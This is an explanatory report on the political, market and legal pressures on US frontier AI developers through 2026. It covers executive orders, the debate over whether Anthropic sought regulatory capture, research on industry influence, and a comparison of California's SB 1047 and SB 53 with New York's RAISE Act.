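# Political and Regulatory Pressures on AI Development in the United States

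## Who can put pressure on an AI developer, and by what means

A few American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, build most of the world's frontier models, which are AI models with general capabilities at or near the highest of their time. As of December 2026, Congress has passed no general law on how these companies must test such models or when they may release them. But presidents, agencies, state legislatures, courts, investors, customers and rivals all have some influence over the companies, and the companies have some influence over politicians in return.

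Anthropic faced several of these pressures within a few months of 2026. In April Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, left his new job as head of the federal model-testing body after less than a week; sources told the Washington Post that the administration pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic. In June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that in effect forced Anthropic to take its Mythos and Fable models off the market. The department dropped the restriction by the end of the month, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he was satisfied with the company's safety plans, according to the Ukrainian reporter Сизов (2026), in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*. While the restriction lasted, customers who wanted a model like Mythos had to look at rivals. The Pentagon, meanwhile, was excluding Anthropic from its contracts. It is hard to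 say how much of this was about safety, because officials were in an open quarrel with Anthropic but also had some reason to worry about Mythos. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reported that Anthropic itself had called the model too dangerous for public release.

### What the government can use

Officials have seven main means, which differ a good deal in speed and in how many other people have to agree.

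- A statute is a law that Congress or a state legislature passes. It binds every company it covers and lasts until a legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down.
- An executive order is a president's binding instruction to federal agencies. It reaches companies through what the agencies then do, and it cannot by itself create or repeal a statute.
- Procurement is government buying, including the conditions that officials write into contracts. A company that wants the sale has to accept the conditions. The sales are substantial: in May 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).
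- Research funding decides which questions scientists can afford to study, and so which safety problems get attention outside the companies.
- Export licences let the Commerce Department forbid a company to sell chips or technology abroad without permission. A firm that cannot easily separate its foreign users from its American ones may have to withdraw a product from both.
- Lawsuits by the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission or a state's attorney general can end in penalties. Even a weak case costs a company time and may bring its internal documents into the open.
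- Public threats need no legal authority at all. They work when a company believes that one of the other means will follow.

### What the companies can use

The companies have fewer formal powers and a good deal of access.

- Lobbying puts a company's case to officials before they decide. Some of it happens in public: the White House received over 10,000 comments before it wrote its 2025 AI strategy, by the count in the R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*.
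- Election spending helps friendly candidates and frightens unfriendly ones. The usual vehicle is the super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend without limit but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.
- Expertise gives companies influence because they know their own models best. An agency that wants to write a test for a frontier model will probably have to ask the people who built it.
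- Jobs move people, and their habits of mind, between industry and government. Under the US Tech Force, a programme that began at the end of 2025, nearly 30 AI companies can place about 1,000 employees in federal departments for two years each. Most of those companies have donated to Trump directly or indirectly, according to Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*.

Private access is harder to trace than public comment. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, President Trump rejected a draft order on AI security hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May 2026, reportedly after David Sacks, a venture capitalist and his former AI adviser, raised concerns. Trump signed a milder version on 2 June. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* compared the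 two texts and found that the draft let developers give the government up to 90 days with a new model before other partners received it, which the final order cut to 30. An objection from a former official who invests in technology is not the same as lobbying by a company, but lobbyists seek the same kind of access.

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's efforts turn a policy that should serve the public into one that serves the industry. Lobbying alone is not capture, since a company can ask for something that is also good policy. A charge of capture needs evidence that the industry's efforts changed the policy and that the result serves the industry at the public's expense. The shorter review window might be an example of capture, but the change alone does not show this, because 30 days might be enough time for a review.

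### What the market does

Commercial incentives are the rewards and penalties that revenue, investors and competitors attach to a company's choices, whether or not anyone intends them. Investors can withhold the money developers need for data centres, and they watch politics closely. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the November 2026 midterm elections. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) attributes the fall to the new balance in Congress, although a fall that large probably had other causes too. Customers exert pressure through the products they choose. A bank may insist on a reliable model, while a consumer may leave a chatbot that refuses too many requests.

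Competitors put pressure on a developer by releasing their own products, because a company that spends three more months on testing may lose those months of sales. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, called on the industry to slow the development of its most advanced models. They addressed the whole industry, presumably because a firm that slows down alone mostly helps its rivals. Trump almost immediately dismissed such warnings as a hoax and insisted that the country keep its lead. One former OpenAI employee, David Robinson, who had spent more than three years there and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier releases, wrote the following month that the company rushed from one launch to the next with too little care, in his view. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *白宫大动作，万亿赛道，传来重磅消息* (2026), describes both the call and Robinson's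 article.

### What a president can do alone, and who can stop it

Without a new vote in Congress, a president can direct agencies, replace most of the people who run them, set buying policy within the procurement laws, and use powers that Congress granted in older statutes. The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed to steer industry during the Korean War, and export controls have both served as bases for AI rules. A president cannot, however, repeal a statute, cancel a state's law or spend money that Congress has not appropriated. In November 2025 Trump ordered the Energy Department to build a national AI research platform, the Genesis Mission. Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* reproduces the order, which opens by invoking his authority under the Constitution and the laws. The order names no budget or source of funds, as Converge Digest's *The Genesis Mission*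 pointed out.

Congress can do all of those things, but slowly. A bill has to pass the House and the Senate, where most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. The president then has to sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber has to vote to override a veto. Congressional committees need much less agreement to demand documents and compel officials and executives to testify.

States don't need federal permission to regulate companies that sell to their residents. Developers rarely build a separate model for one state, so a law in California or New York can change a product for the whole country. Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption, but an executive order alone cannot. An order that Trump signed in December 2025 therefore works indirectly. According to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, it set up a task force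 to challenge state AI laws in court and made certain federal funds conditional on a state having no "onerous" AI laws.

Courts can act only after somebody sues. A judge can then block a government action that exceeds its statutory authority or violates the Constitution, and can suspend it while the case is pending. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. In 2024, in *NRA v. Vullo*, the Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private parties to punish or suppress views the government dislikes. But a company that wins after a year in court cannot recover the lost time, and one that depends partly on federal contracts may prefer to comply quietly. A judge also has very little to review when a company has signed a voluntary agreement, even if it did so unwillingly.

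The term authoritarian-leaning describes conduct that weakens courts, elections, the press or critics as checks on those in power. It is judged by conduct rather than party because defying a court order does the same damage under a president of either party, and because the powers one president builds up pass to the next, who may be from the other party. Judging by party would also mean reaching a conclusion before looking at the evidence. Government can be forceful or unwise without being authoritarian-leaning. Revoking a predecessor's order and declining to regulate an industry are ordinary politics, since the next president or Congress can reverse either. Denying a company a contract because it criticised the president would be authoritarian-leaning, though the motive is usually hard to prove.

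### Who has steered federal policy since 2023

President Biden signed the first broad federal order on AI safety, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. Most of it directed agencies to produce guidance on testing, labelling AI-made content, discrimination and the government's own use of AI. It also used the Defense Production Act to require developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to tell the government about their training runs, the security of their models and the results of their safety tests. Few models, if any, had reached that threshold at the time. The Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute in the following weeks to develop tests. Cameron describes Biden's approach as voluntary, which is accurate except for the reporting requirement, and that requirement gave officials no power to stop a release.

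Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). Three days later he signed another order directing his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an action plan (Federal Register, 2025).

*America's AI Action Plan* appeared in July 2025 under the names of Sacks, then special adviser for AI and crypto, the science adviser Michael Kratsios, and Marco Rubio as national security adviser. It presents AI as a race for global dominance, and its three pillars are accelerating innovation, building infrastructure, and leading in international diplomacy and security. The plan directs agencies to find and remove rules that hold AI back, and it supports open models, which anyone can download and modify. It also calls for faster permits for data centres and power supply. Abroad,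 it proposes selling allies complete packages of American chips, models and software, and tightening controls on chips going to rivals.

Much of the plan's text supports critics who call it a charter for deregulation, but it also had a narrower safety agenda. It recommended screening orders for synthetic DNA and researching how models work internally and how to control them. It also asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, to test frontier models for national security risks. The plan largely dropped the Biden order's focus on discrimination and other social harms.

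By the middle of 2026, most of the people behind the plan's AI policy had left. Sacks left in March. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who had helped shape the plan, was leaving at the end of June to start an outside policy institution (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*). *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Burns left CAISI in April and that his successor, Chris Fall, left in July, when Arvind Raman, the director of CAISI's parent agency, became acting head. For about eight months, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, coordinated AI policy across the departments, according to *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* (The Information).

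Policy turned towards testing under Wiles, with the June order that asks companies to let the government examine new frontier models before wider release. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported that Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent encouraged some oversight behind the scenes, while Sacks and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, feared that it would slow development or reduce competition. The two camps partly agreed, since Bessent too wanted the industry to regulate itself and called warnings of human extinction alarmist.

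On 29 September 2026 Trump had company leaders sign an accord on the safety of frontier models. 凤凰网 reported that it is voluntary and has no legal force. The signing came a week after a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which three-quarters of Americans worried that AI companies were doing far too little to prevent serious harm. Scott Kupor, a co-chair of the new White House task force on AI, defended the voluntary approach, telling Curi that rigid legislation could be obsolete at once. He and others also argue that outside audits and direct reports to company boards carry heavy consequences under securities law, since a company that misleads its investors about risk can face a lawsuit. That gives investors some protection but does less for people who own no shares and would still bear the harm.

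Trump named the task force the Super Intelligence Force and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Its other members include Michael and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and it answers to the president and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days to report, so its recommendations are due around the end of January 2027.

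By then control of Congress and the leadership of the White House staff will both have changed. Republicans lost Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026, and three days later Trump announced that Stephen Miller, then a deputy, would replace Wiles as chief of staff from 9 November (Whisnant, 2026, *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles*). If the October arrangement stands, Clayton's group now answers to Miller, and the camp that favoured some oversight has lost its best-placed member. CAISI still had no permanent leader that month. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), its staff were reporting to the White House and it had stopped publishing its research.

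Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Smith expects this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, without ending the patchwork of state laws. Tougher oversight seems more likely than a federal standard, because a committee can issue a subpoena without the president's consent, while a standard would need his signature or a veto-proof majority.

Because many people apply pressure at once, often for more than one reason, it helps to ask the same four questions about every case. Who applied the pressure? What means did they use? What did the company or agency do differently as a result? Did the change lead to more testing, stronger safeguards and more outsiders able to check the company's work, or did it reduce these safety measures?

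## The dispute over whether safety rules protect the largest companies

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting startups. Sacks was replying to Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy. *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reports that Clark had shared an essay about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading.

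The charge is that Anthropic scares lawmakers into passing rules that it can afford and smaller companies cannot. Sacks tied this to a wider argument that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies in a race with China, which he called the only other country with the talent and resources to win. His colleague Sriram Krishnan accused safety groups of trying to "sneak in" national rules through their influence in California. Krishnan had a point, since a California law can reach well beyond the state. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) describes both men's positions.

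Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, the company's chief executive replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed to SB 53, a new California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols and exempts any company with annual revenue below $500 million. He said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that tens of thousands of startups buy Anthropic's products, so the company would lose by harming them. Amodei also said he would prefer a single federal standard, but that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.

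Several people who joined the argument had money at stake. Reid Hoffman, who called Anthropic "one of the good guys", is a partner at a venture capital firm that has invested in it. Elon Musk, who endorsed Sacks's side in one word, runs a competitor. Sacks denied targeting Anthropic, and Nolan reports that he cited the White House's recent approval of Anthropic's Claude for government use. Sacks thought the company had chosen to present itself as an enemy of the administration, a view that gets some support from Amodei's having once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord".

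Anthropic, the only major developer to back SB 53, did not withdraw its support for the bill, which was already law. In December Amodei met administration officials and senators of both parties to try to mend relations, as Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*. The episode may have affected other developers more, since they could now see that supporting a safety law might bring a public attack from the White House.

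### The opposite accusation

Critics of the administration also allege regulatory capture, but by the companies that resist rules. In November 2025, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argued in *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* that the White House was putting corporate-friendly deregulation ahead of consumer protection. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes the industry's influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

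The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* makes a version of this charge that includes Anthropic. It argues that companies support safety policy as long as they run it. According to the paper, the Biden administration let industry expertise lead its work on AI safety and signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Yet large parts of the industry fought SB 1047, a California bill from the same year that was stricter than SB 53 and would have put binding requirements on the largest developers.

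### What capture theory says

The economist George Stigler supplied the theory behind both accusations. Stigler (1971) treated regulation as something that industries demand and politicians supply, and asked how relatively small groups manage to get it. His best-known conclusion is that an industry, as a rule, acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese note in their chapter on the article that it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture".

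The mechanism depends on how a policy distributes gains and losses. Suppose a rule costs 100 million consumers $1 a year each and gives five companies $20 million each. Each company has good reason to hire lobbyists, support friendly candidates and offer jobs to retiring officials. Few consumers would fight a rule to save $1 a year, and most would never hear of it. ProMarket (2021) traces this reasoning to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that compact groups organise more easily than large, scattered ones.

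This reasoning also applies to rules that are too lax. A few AI developers would save money if a testing requirement disappeared, while the people an accident might hurt are numerous and unorganised, and do not know that they would be the ones hurt. The theory therefore predicts that an industry will sometimes get too little regulation. It is a poor guide to which accusation is right, because it fits almost any policy that some company likes.

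Later scholars have been more cautious. One contributor to ProMarket lists Stigler's famous sentence first among the weaknesses of his article, because it is overstated. Moss and Carpenter, who treat capture as a matter of degree, write that newer research has undermined the old view that large firms always buy regulators and ruin the public interest.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and David Moss, a historian of economic policy, also set out what a person alleging capture has to prove. They edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2013), and New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes their three-part definition. First, there must be a public interest that the regulation ought to serve. Second, the regulation, as written or as applied, must move "consistently or repeatedly" away from that interest and towards the industry's. Third, the industry's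 own "intent and action" must have caused the move.

The public interest is the hardest of these to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested basing the definition on statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. An agency would then be captured if it served an industry against the purpose of its own statute. This works well for an old agency with a clear mandate, but less well for AI, where Congress has passed no general law on frontier models.

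### How a fixed cost favours large companies

Sacks's argument depends on compliance costs, the money a company spends to obey a rule. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $2 million a year, regardless of size, for staff to run the required tests, write reports and answer the regulator's questions. A firm that earns $20 million a year would spend 10% of its revenue on compliance, an amount that may equal its entire profit. A firm that earns $20 billion would spend 0.01%. The law burdens the small firm far more relative to its revenue, so the large firm might welcome it despite the cost.

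Safety rules in some other industries have been harder on small companies than on large ones. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving that a medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their cost led many small banks to close or sell. Peltzman accepts that such rules may still do more good than harm.

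An exemption for companies with revenue below $500 million changes the result.

| Annual revenue | Share of revenue lost with no exemption | Share lost with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 10% | 0% |
| $499 million | 0.4% | 0% |
| $500 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $20 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The smallest firm now pays nothing, so the law slightly favours it over the $20 billion firm. Companies just above the threshold have the strongest complaint. A firm with $500 million in revenue pays 0.4% of that revenue, 40 times the share the $20 billion firm pays, and it takes on the whole cost in the year it crosses the threshold. But that cost is unlikely to stop a company of that size from competing.

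The companies' revenues also make it seem unlikely that Anthropic supported SB 53 to gain a competitive advantage. Amodei put Anthropic's revenue at an annual rate of $7 billion in October 2025, so a $2 million cost would have been about 0.03% of it. Google's parent company had roughly 50 times as much revenue. If a fixed cost gave the largest company the greatest advantage, Google, which did not campaign for the bill, had more reason to do so than Anthropic.

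Real costs are more complicated than this. Testing costs more for a company with more models, which would make the burden more even. A rule that delays a release could cost far more than $2 million, and an exempt startup might still have to produce safety documents because a large customer insists on them. A threshold in one state's law also doesn't exempt a startup from a neighbouring state's law that has no threshold. This last point is probably Sacks's best reply, since his complaint was about state regulation as a whole.

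Some opponents of AI-specific rules reach a similar conclusion without accusing any company of bad faith. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that laws written for one technology tend to entrench established companies, because they are the best organised when legislators draft the details. He would rather leave AI to general law on fraud, injury and contracts, which courts can adapt case by case. The industry would then have no AI statute to shape. But courts mostly act after someone has suffered harm, which helps little if the harm is very large or the victim cannot find out what a developer knew.

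*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) also opposes a central AI regulator, but is sceptical that AI companies want one for protection. It concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. Its larger concern is that other groups, such as lawyers, universities and the healthcare industry, might use an AI regulator to protect themselves from AI.

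### What researchers have found about industry influence

Most research on the subject measures how much access companies have, or what they say when they get it. Evidence about whether they changed a policy is much rarer.

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, universities and civil society, and the researchers did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a list of ways an industry might influence policy and asked which ones mattered.

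| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy: meetings, dinners, briefings and other direct lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture: shaping research through money and computing power | 10 |
| Information management: withholding facts or releasing only helpful ones | 9 |
| Status: the deference that officials show to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
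| Media capture: influence through the press | 7 |

Most of the experts feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three suggested that companies might use regulation against their competitors, and two of them doubted it. One said that developers had little to protect because their products were not yet commercially successful. The other said that regulatory barriers mattered little compared with the billion-dollar cost of training runs. The first reason is out of date, now that Anthropic and OpenAI earn billions, but the second is still somewhat persuasive.

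Most of the experts also did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. The interviews took place a year before Trump returned to office, so they reveal little about his administration. There were only 17, some with people chosen because they were easy to reach, and they show what informed observers believed rather than how often companies got the policies they wanted.

The interviewees ranked lobbying high, and it has grown. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, with industry hiring 85% of them. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. Meta reported about $24 million, but that covers all its federal lobbying, including on privacy and competition law. Anthropic therefore spent relatively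 little on federal lobbying in the year before Sacks accused it. However, these figures exclude lobbying of state governments, and Sacks's complaint was about state law.

Companies also reach legislators by testifying. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach describes the technology industry as overwhelmingly represented and counts ten of sixteen participants as its representatives. But the paper's appendix lists 21 witnesses, of whom eight worked in the industry, three more had partial ties to it and two had left it. Three of the eight ran small companies that make or detect synthetic media, rather than frontier developers.

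Leach's analysis is stronger on what senators took from the witnesses. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the first hearing that AI might one day help cure cancer but that current systems could not. At the second hearing Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat. Leach found the same pattern in claims that AI's progress is unstoppable and that America must stay ahead of China. This looks like agenda-setting, although senators may have believed these things before any executive said them.

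At that first hearing, Altman also called for a federal agency to license the most capable models. A licensing requirement fits Stigler's theory much better than a disclosure law does, because it can keep competitors out of the market. Altman said new rules should not hold back smaller companies, and Congress never created the agency. But his proposal did a lot to make people suspicious of AI executives who ask for regulation.

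Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested a narrower theory, that of information capture. Legal scholars use the term for cases where an industry gives regulators so much technical material that nobody else can keep up. Tran and colleagues gathered 13,698 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. After dropping very short comments, duplicates and unreadable files, they used a language model to extract the evidence cited in each of the remaining 2,664 comments.

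In comments of equal length, businesses gave fewer citations than almost every other group. Universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations gave 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations, which usually speak for an industry, cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual companies did, so companies may be leaving the legal arguments to them.

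Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone are probably not a means of information capture. This is evidence against one form of the accusation, but not the others. A citation count cannot show whose advice an agency took, and a company that can contact the White House directly has less need to fill its public comments with citations.

### When safety work becomes an argument against rules

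The studies above treat safety and industry influence as separate matters. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies can use safety research to hold off regulation. Its main example is evaluations, or tests of what a model can do. A company publicly promises to add certain safeguards if a test finds a dangerous capability, and presents the tests as rigorous enough to support that promise. It then tells legislators that the science of testing is too young to write into law.

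Both OpenAI and Anthropic have used the second half of this argument. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that the science of evaluating AI risks was "nascent". In a 2024 letter about SB 1047, Amodei called the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". The two halves can both be true, because a test can be good enough for a company to use and revise every few months but too unsettled for a statute that may last twenty years. Still, the argument is convenient for the companies, since nobody has said how mature the science must become before they would accept binding rules.

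Yew and Judge do not claim that the safety techniques fail, or that companies adopt them in bad faith. They work from public documents, which show what companies argued but not whether a legislature did less as a result. They come closest to showing such an effect with the European Union's AI Act. Google asked for the Act to leave out open-source software, and the final text exempts much of it, but Google was far from the only supporter of that exemption.

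Industry may also influence which dangers count as safety problems. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences for harms to users' minds, such as addiction and the loss of skills. They found 10 such papers among about 18,000 from 2025. They name the industry's hold over academic research as one of five likely reasons for the low number, along with the difficulty of measuring these harms. If they are right, a safety law based on the best available research could still overlook harms from heavy use of the products.

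In a broader study, Birhane and colleagues searched news coverage of major AI events for known methods of corporate influence. They identified 27 patterns, similar to those that tobacco, drug and oil companies have used, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. News reports are a reasonable place to look for these methods, but journalists write about influence when it is striking, so the study can't show how often the methods succeed.

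### Did Anthropic capture state regulation?

Anthropic's part in SB 53 partly meets the third requirement of Carpenter and Moss's test, action by the industry. The company publicly backed the bill and says it contributed to the exemption. But Sacks made the much broader claim that Anthropic was principally responsible for state AI regulation. To support it, he would need to show that legislators in many states acted because of Anthropic, when they had plenty of other reasons to act. Anthropic's 2024 letter also weighs against his claim, since in it the company asked California for a less prescriptive law than the one under discussion.

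On present evidence, the accusation fails the second requirement, that the law move away from the public interest. SB 53 makes large developers disclose how they manage risk, which gives outsiders more to check, and it spares the small companies that Sacks said it would harm. To meet the requirement, critics would have to show that the law does hidden damage to startups or that the disclosures are worthless.

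One version of the accusation applies even with the revenue threshold. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that its competitors have to spend money and it does not. Anthropic had published a safety policy in 2023, two years before SB 53. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also published similar policies, so Anthropic gained little on its main rivals. A company can also want a rule for selfish reasons and be right that the public needs it. Carpenter and Moss's test depends on what the regulation does as well as who wanted it.

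### Did the industry capture the White House?

There is more evidence of industry action here. Sacks was a venture capitalist while he advised the president. In May 2026, after leaving the post, he reportedly objected to the draft order on AI security just before Trump shelved it, and the version Trump later signed shortened the government's review of new models. This sequence suggests industry influence, but no one has shown that Sacks spoke for particular companies or that the shorter review was his idea.

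A match between a policy and a company's wishes does not prove that the company shaped the policy. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* says that many of the plan's recommendations reflect the company's own submission to the White House. Yet three months later Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, which suggests that it had not captured the administration. More likely, Anthropic asked for some things the White House already wanted, such as faster permits for data centres. Lobbying by companies that wanted fewer rules may not have been decisive either, because Trump promised during his campaign to revoke Biden's AI order and might well have done so without it.

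Policy moved mostly in the industry's favour through 2025, and in early 2026 Trump officials were still pressing Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop bills on AI safety and transparency. But Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how, within weeks, the White House was reviving government review of new models before release, an idea its own officials had mocked. A White House fully captured by the industry would not have done that, although the review was voluntary for the companies.

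The disagreement about the public interest is harder to resolve. The administration's best argument is that Americans gain more from rapid progress and a lead over China than from rules that might prevent harms nobody has yet seen. Its critics reply that the people who would bear those harms never agreed to that tradeoff. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which suggests that senators of both parties were unwilling to leave the matter to the companies. The vote left states free to regulate AI, but it set no standard for judging the White House.

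The 2026 order, though a narrow case, is therefore the best available test of this accusation. Records of who contacted the White House between 21 May and 2 June, and what they asked for, would show whether companies sought the shorter review and whether officials had their own reason for it. A congressional committee could demand those records after January 2027, although the White House would probably claim executive privilege.

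## The fight between Washington and the states over AI laws

Only states have enacted binding laws on the safety of frontier models. California enacted the first in September 2025, New York followed in December, and Illinois legislators passed a bill in 2026. Over the same period, Republicans in Congress tried and failed to block such laws, and Trump then told his agencies to fight them by other means. No state has lost an AI law to these efforts so far, although Colorado cut back one of its own while the Justice Department was challenging it in court.

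### California's two bills

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both of California's frontier bills. SB 1047 passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He signed SB 53 exactly a year later. According to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), SB 1047 was the stricter bill. Both bills required developers to disclose their safety plans, but only SB 1047 limited which models they could release.

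| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, at a cost above $100 million | Those training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harms covered | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
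| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and publish a redacted copy | The same |
| Release | Forbidden if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No limit |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down completely | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
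| Cloud providers | Must check who is buying enough computing power to train such a model | No requirement |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Employers may not retaliate | The same |

The gap between the maximum fines under SB 1047 and SB 53 grows with the amount a developer spends on computing power for a model. If a developer spent $1 billion, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Under SB 53 the limit is $1 million, a trivial amount for a company of that size. SB 53 does legally require large developers to follow their own published plans, which was previously voluntary, but each developer writes its own plan and could write a weak one.

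Anthropic obtained several changes to SB 1047 before the final votes. In July 2024 it objected to the creation of a new state agency and to letting the state punish a developer before any harm had occurred. Wiener dropped the agency in August, restricted fines to cases of actual harm or imminent danger, and lowered the standard from "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe to "reasonable care". Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz still opposed it, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, supported the bill.

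In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom objected to targeting the largest models, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Governor Signs AI Governance Measures into Law* (2024) reports. He argued that a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored where people used a model. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that the bill mostly required developers to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it. Newsom's reasoning is also hard to reconcile with his decision to sign SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and reserves most of its duties for the largest companies. SB 53 requires far less of those companies, which suggests that he was at least as worried about how much SB 1047 required as about which models it covered.

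After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their final report, in June 2025, strongly emphasized transparency, and Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around it the following month, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The bill's official sponsors were three advocacy groups: Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. The rebuilt bill still included yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, but amendments in September removed them.

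It is hard to tell who asked for each cut. City & State (2025) attributes the changes to SB 53 to "wealthy and powerful AI developers" as a group. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, had proposed an early version of the bill's exemption for smaller companies. OpenAI asked Newsom in August 2025 to accept compliance with European or federal arrangements in place of the state's rules. It got a small part of this, since California may accept a federal incident-reporting system that is at least as strict as its own.

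### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. The sponsors were State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, whose later run for Congress drew heavy spending from an AI industry super PAC. The bill resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. It forbade releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required incident reports within 72 hours, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

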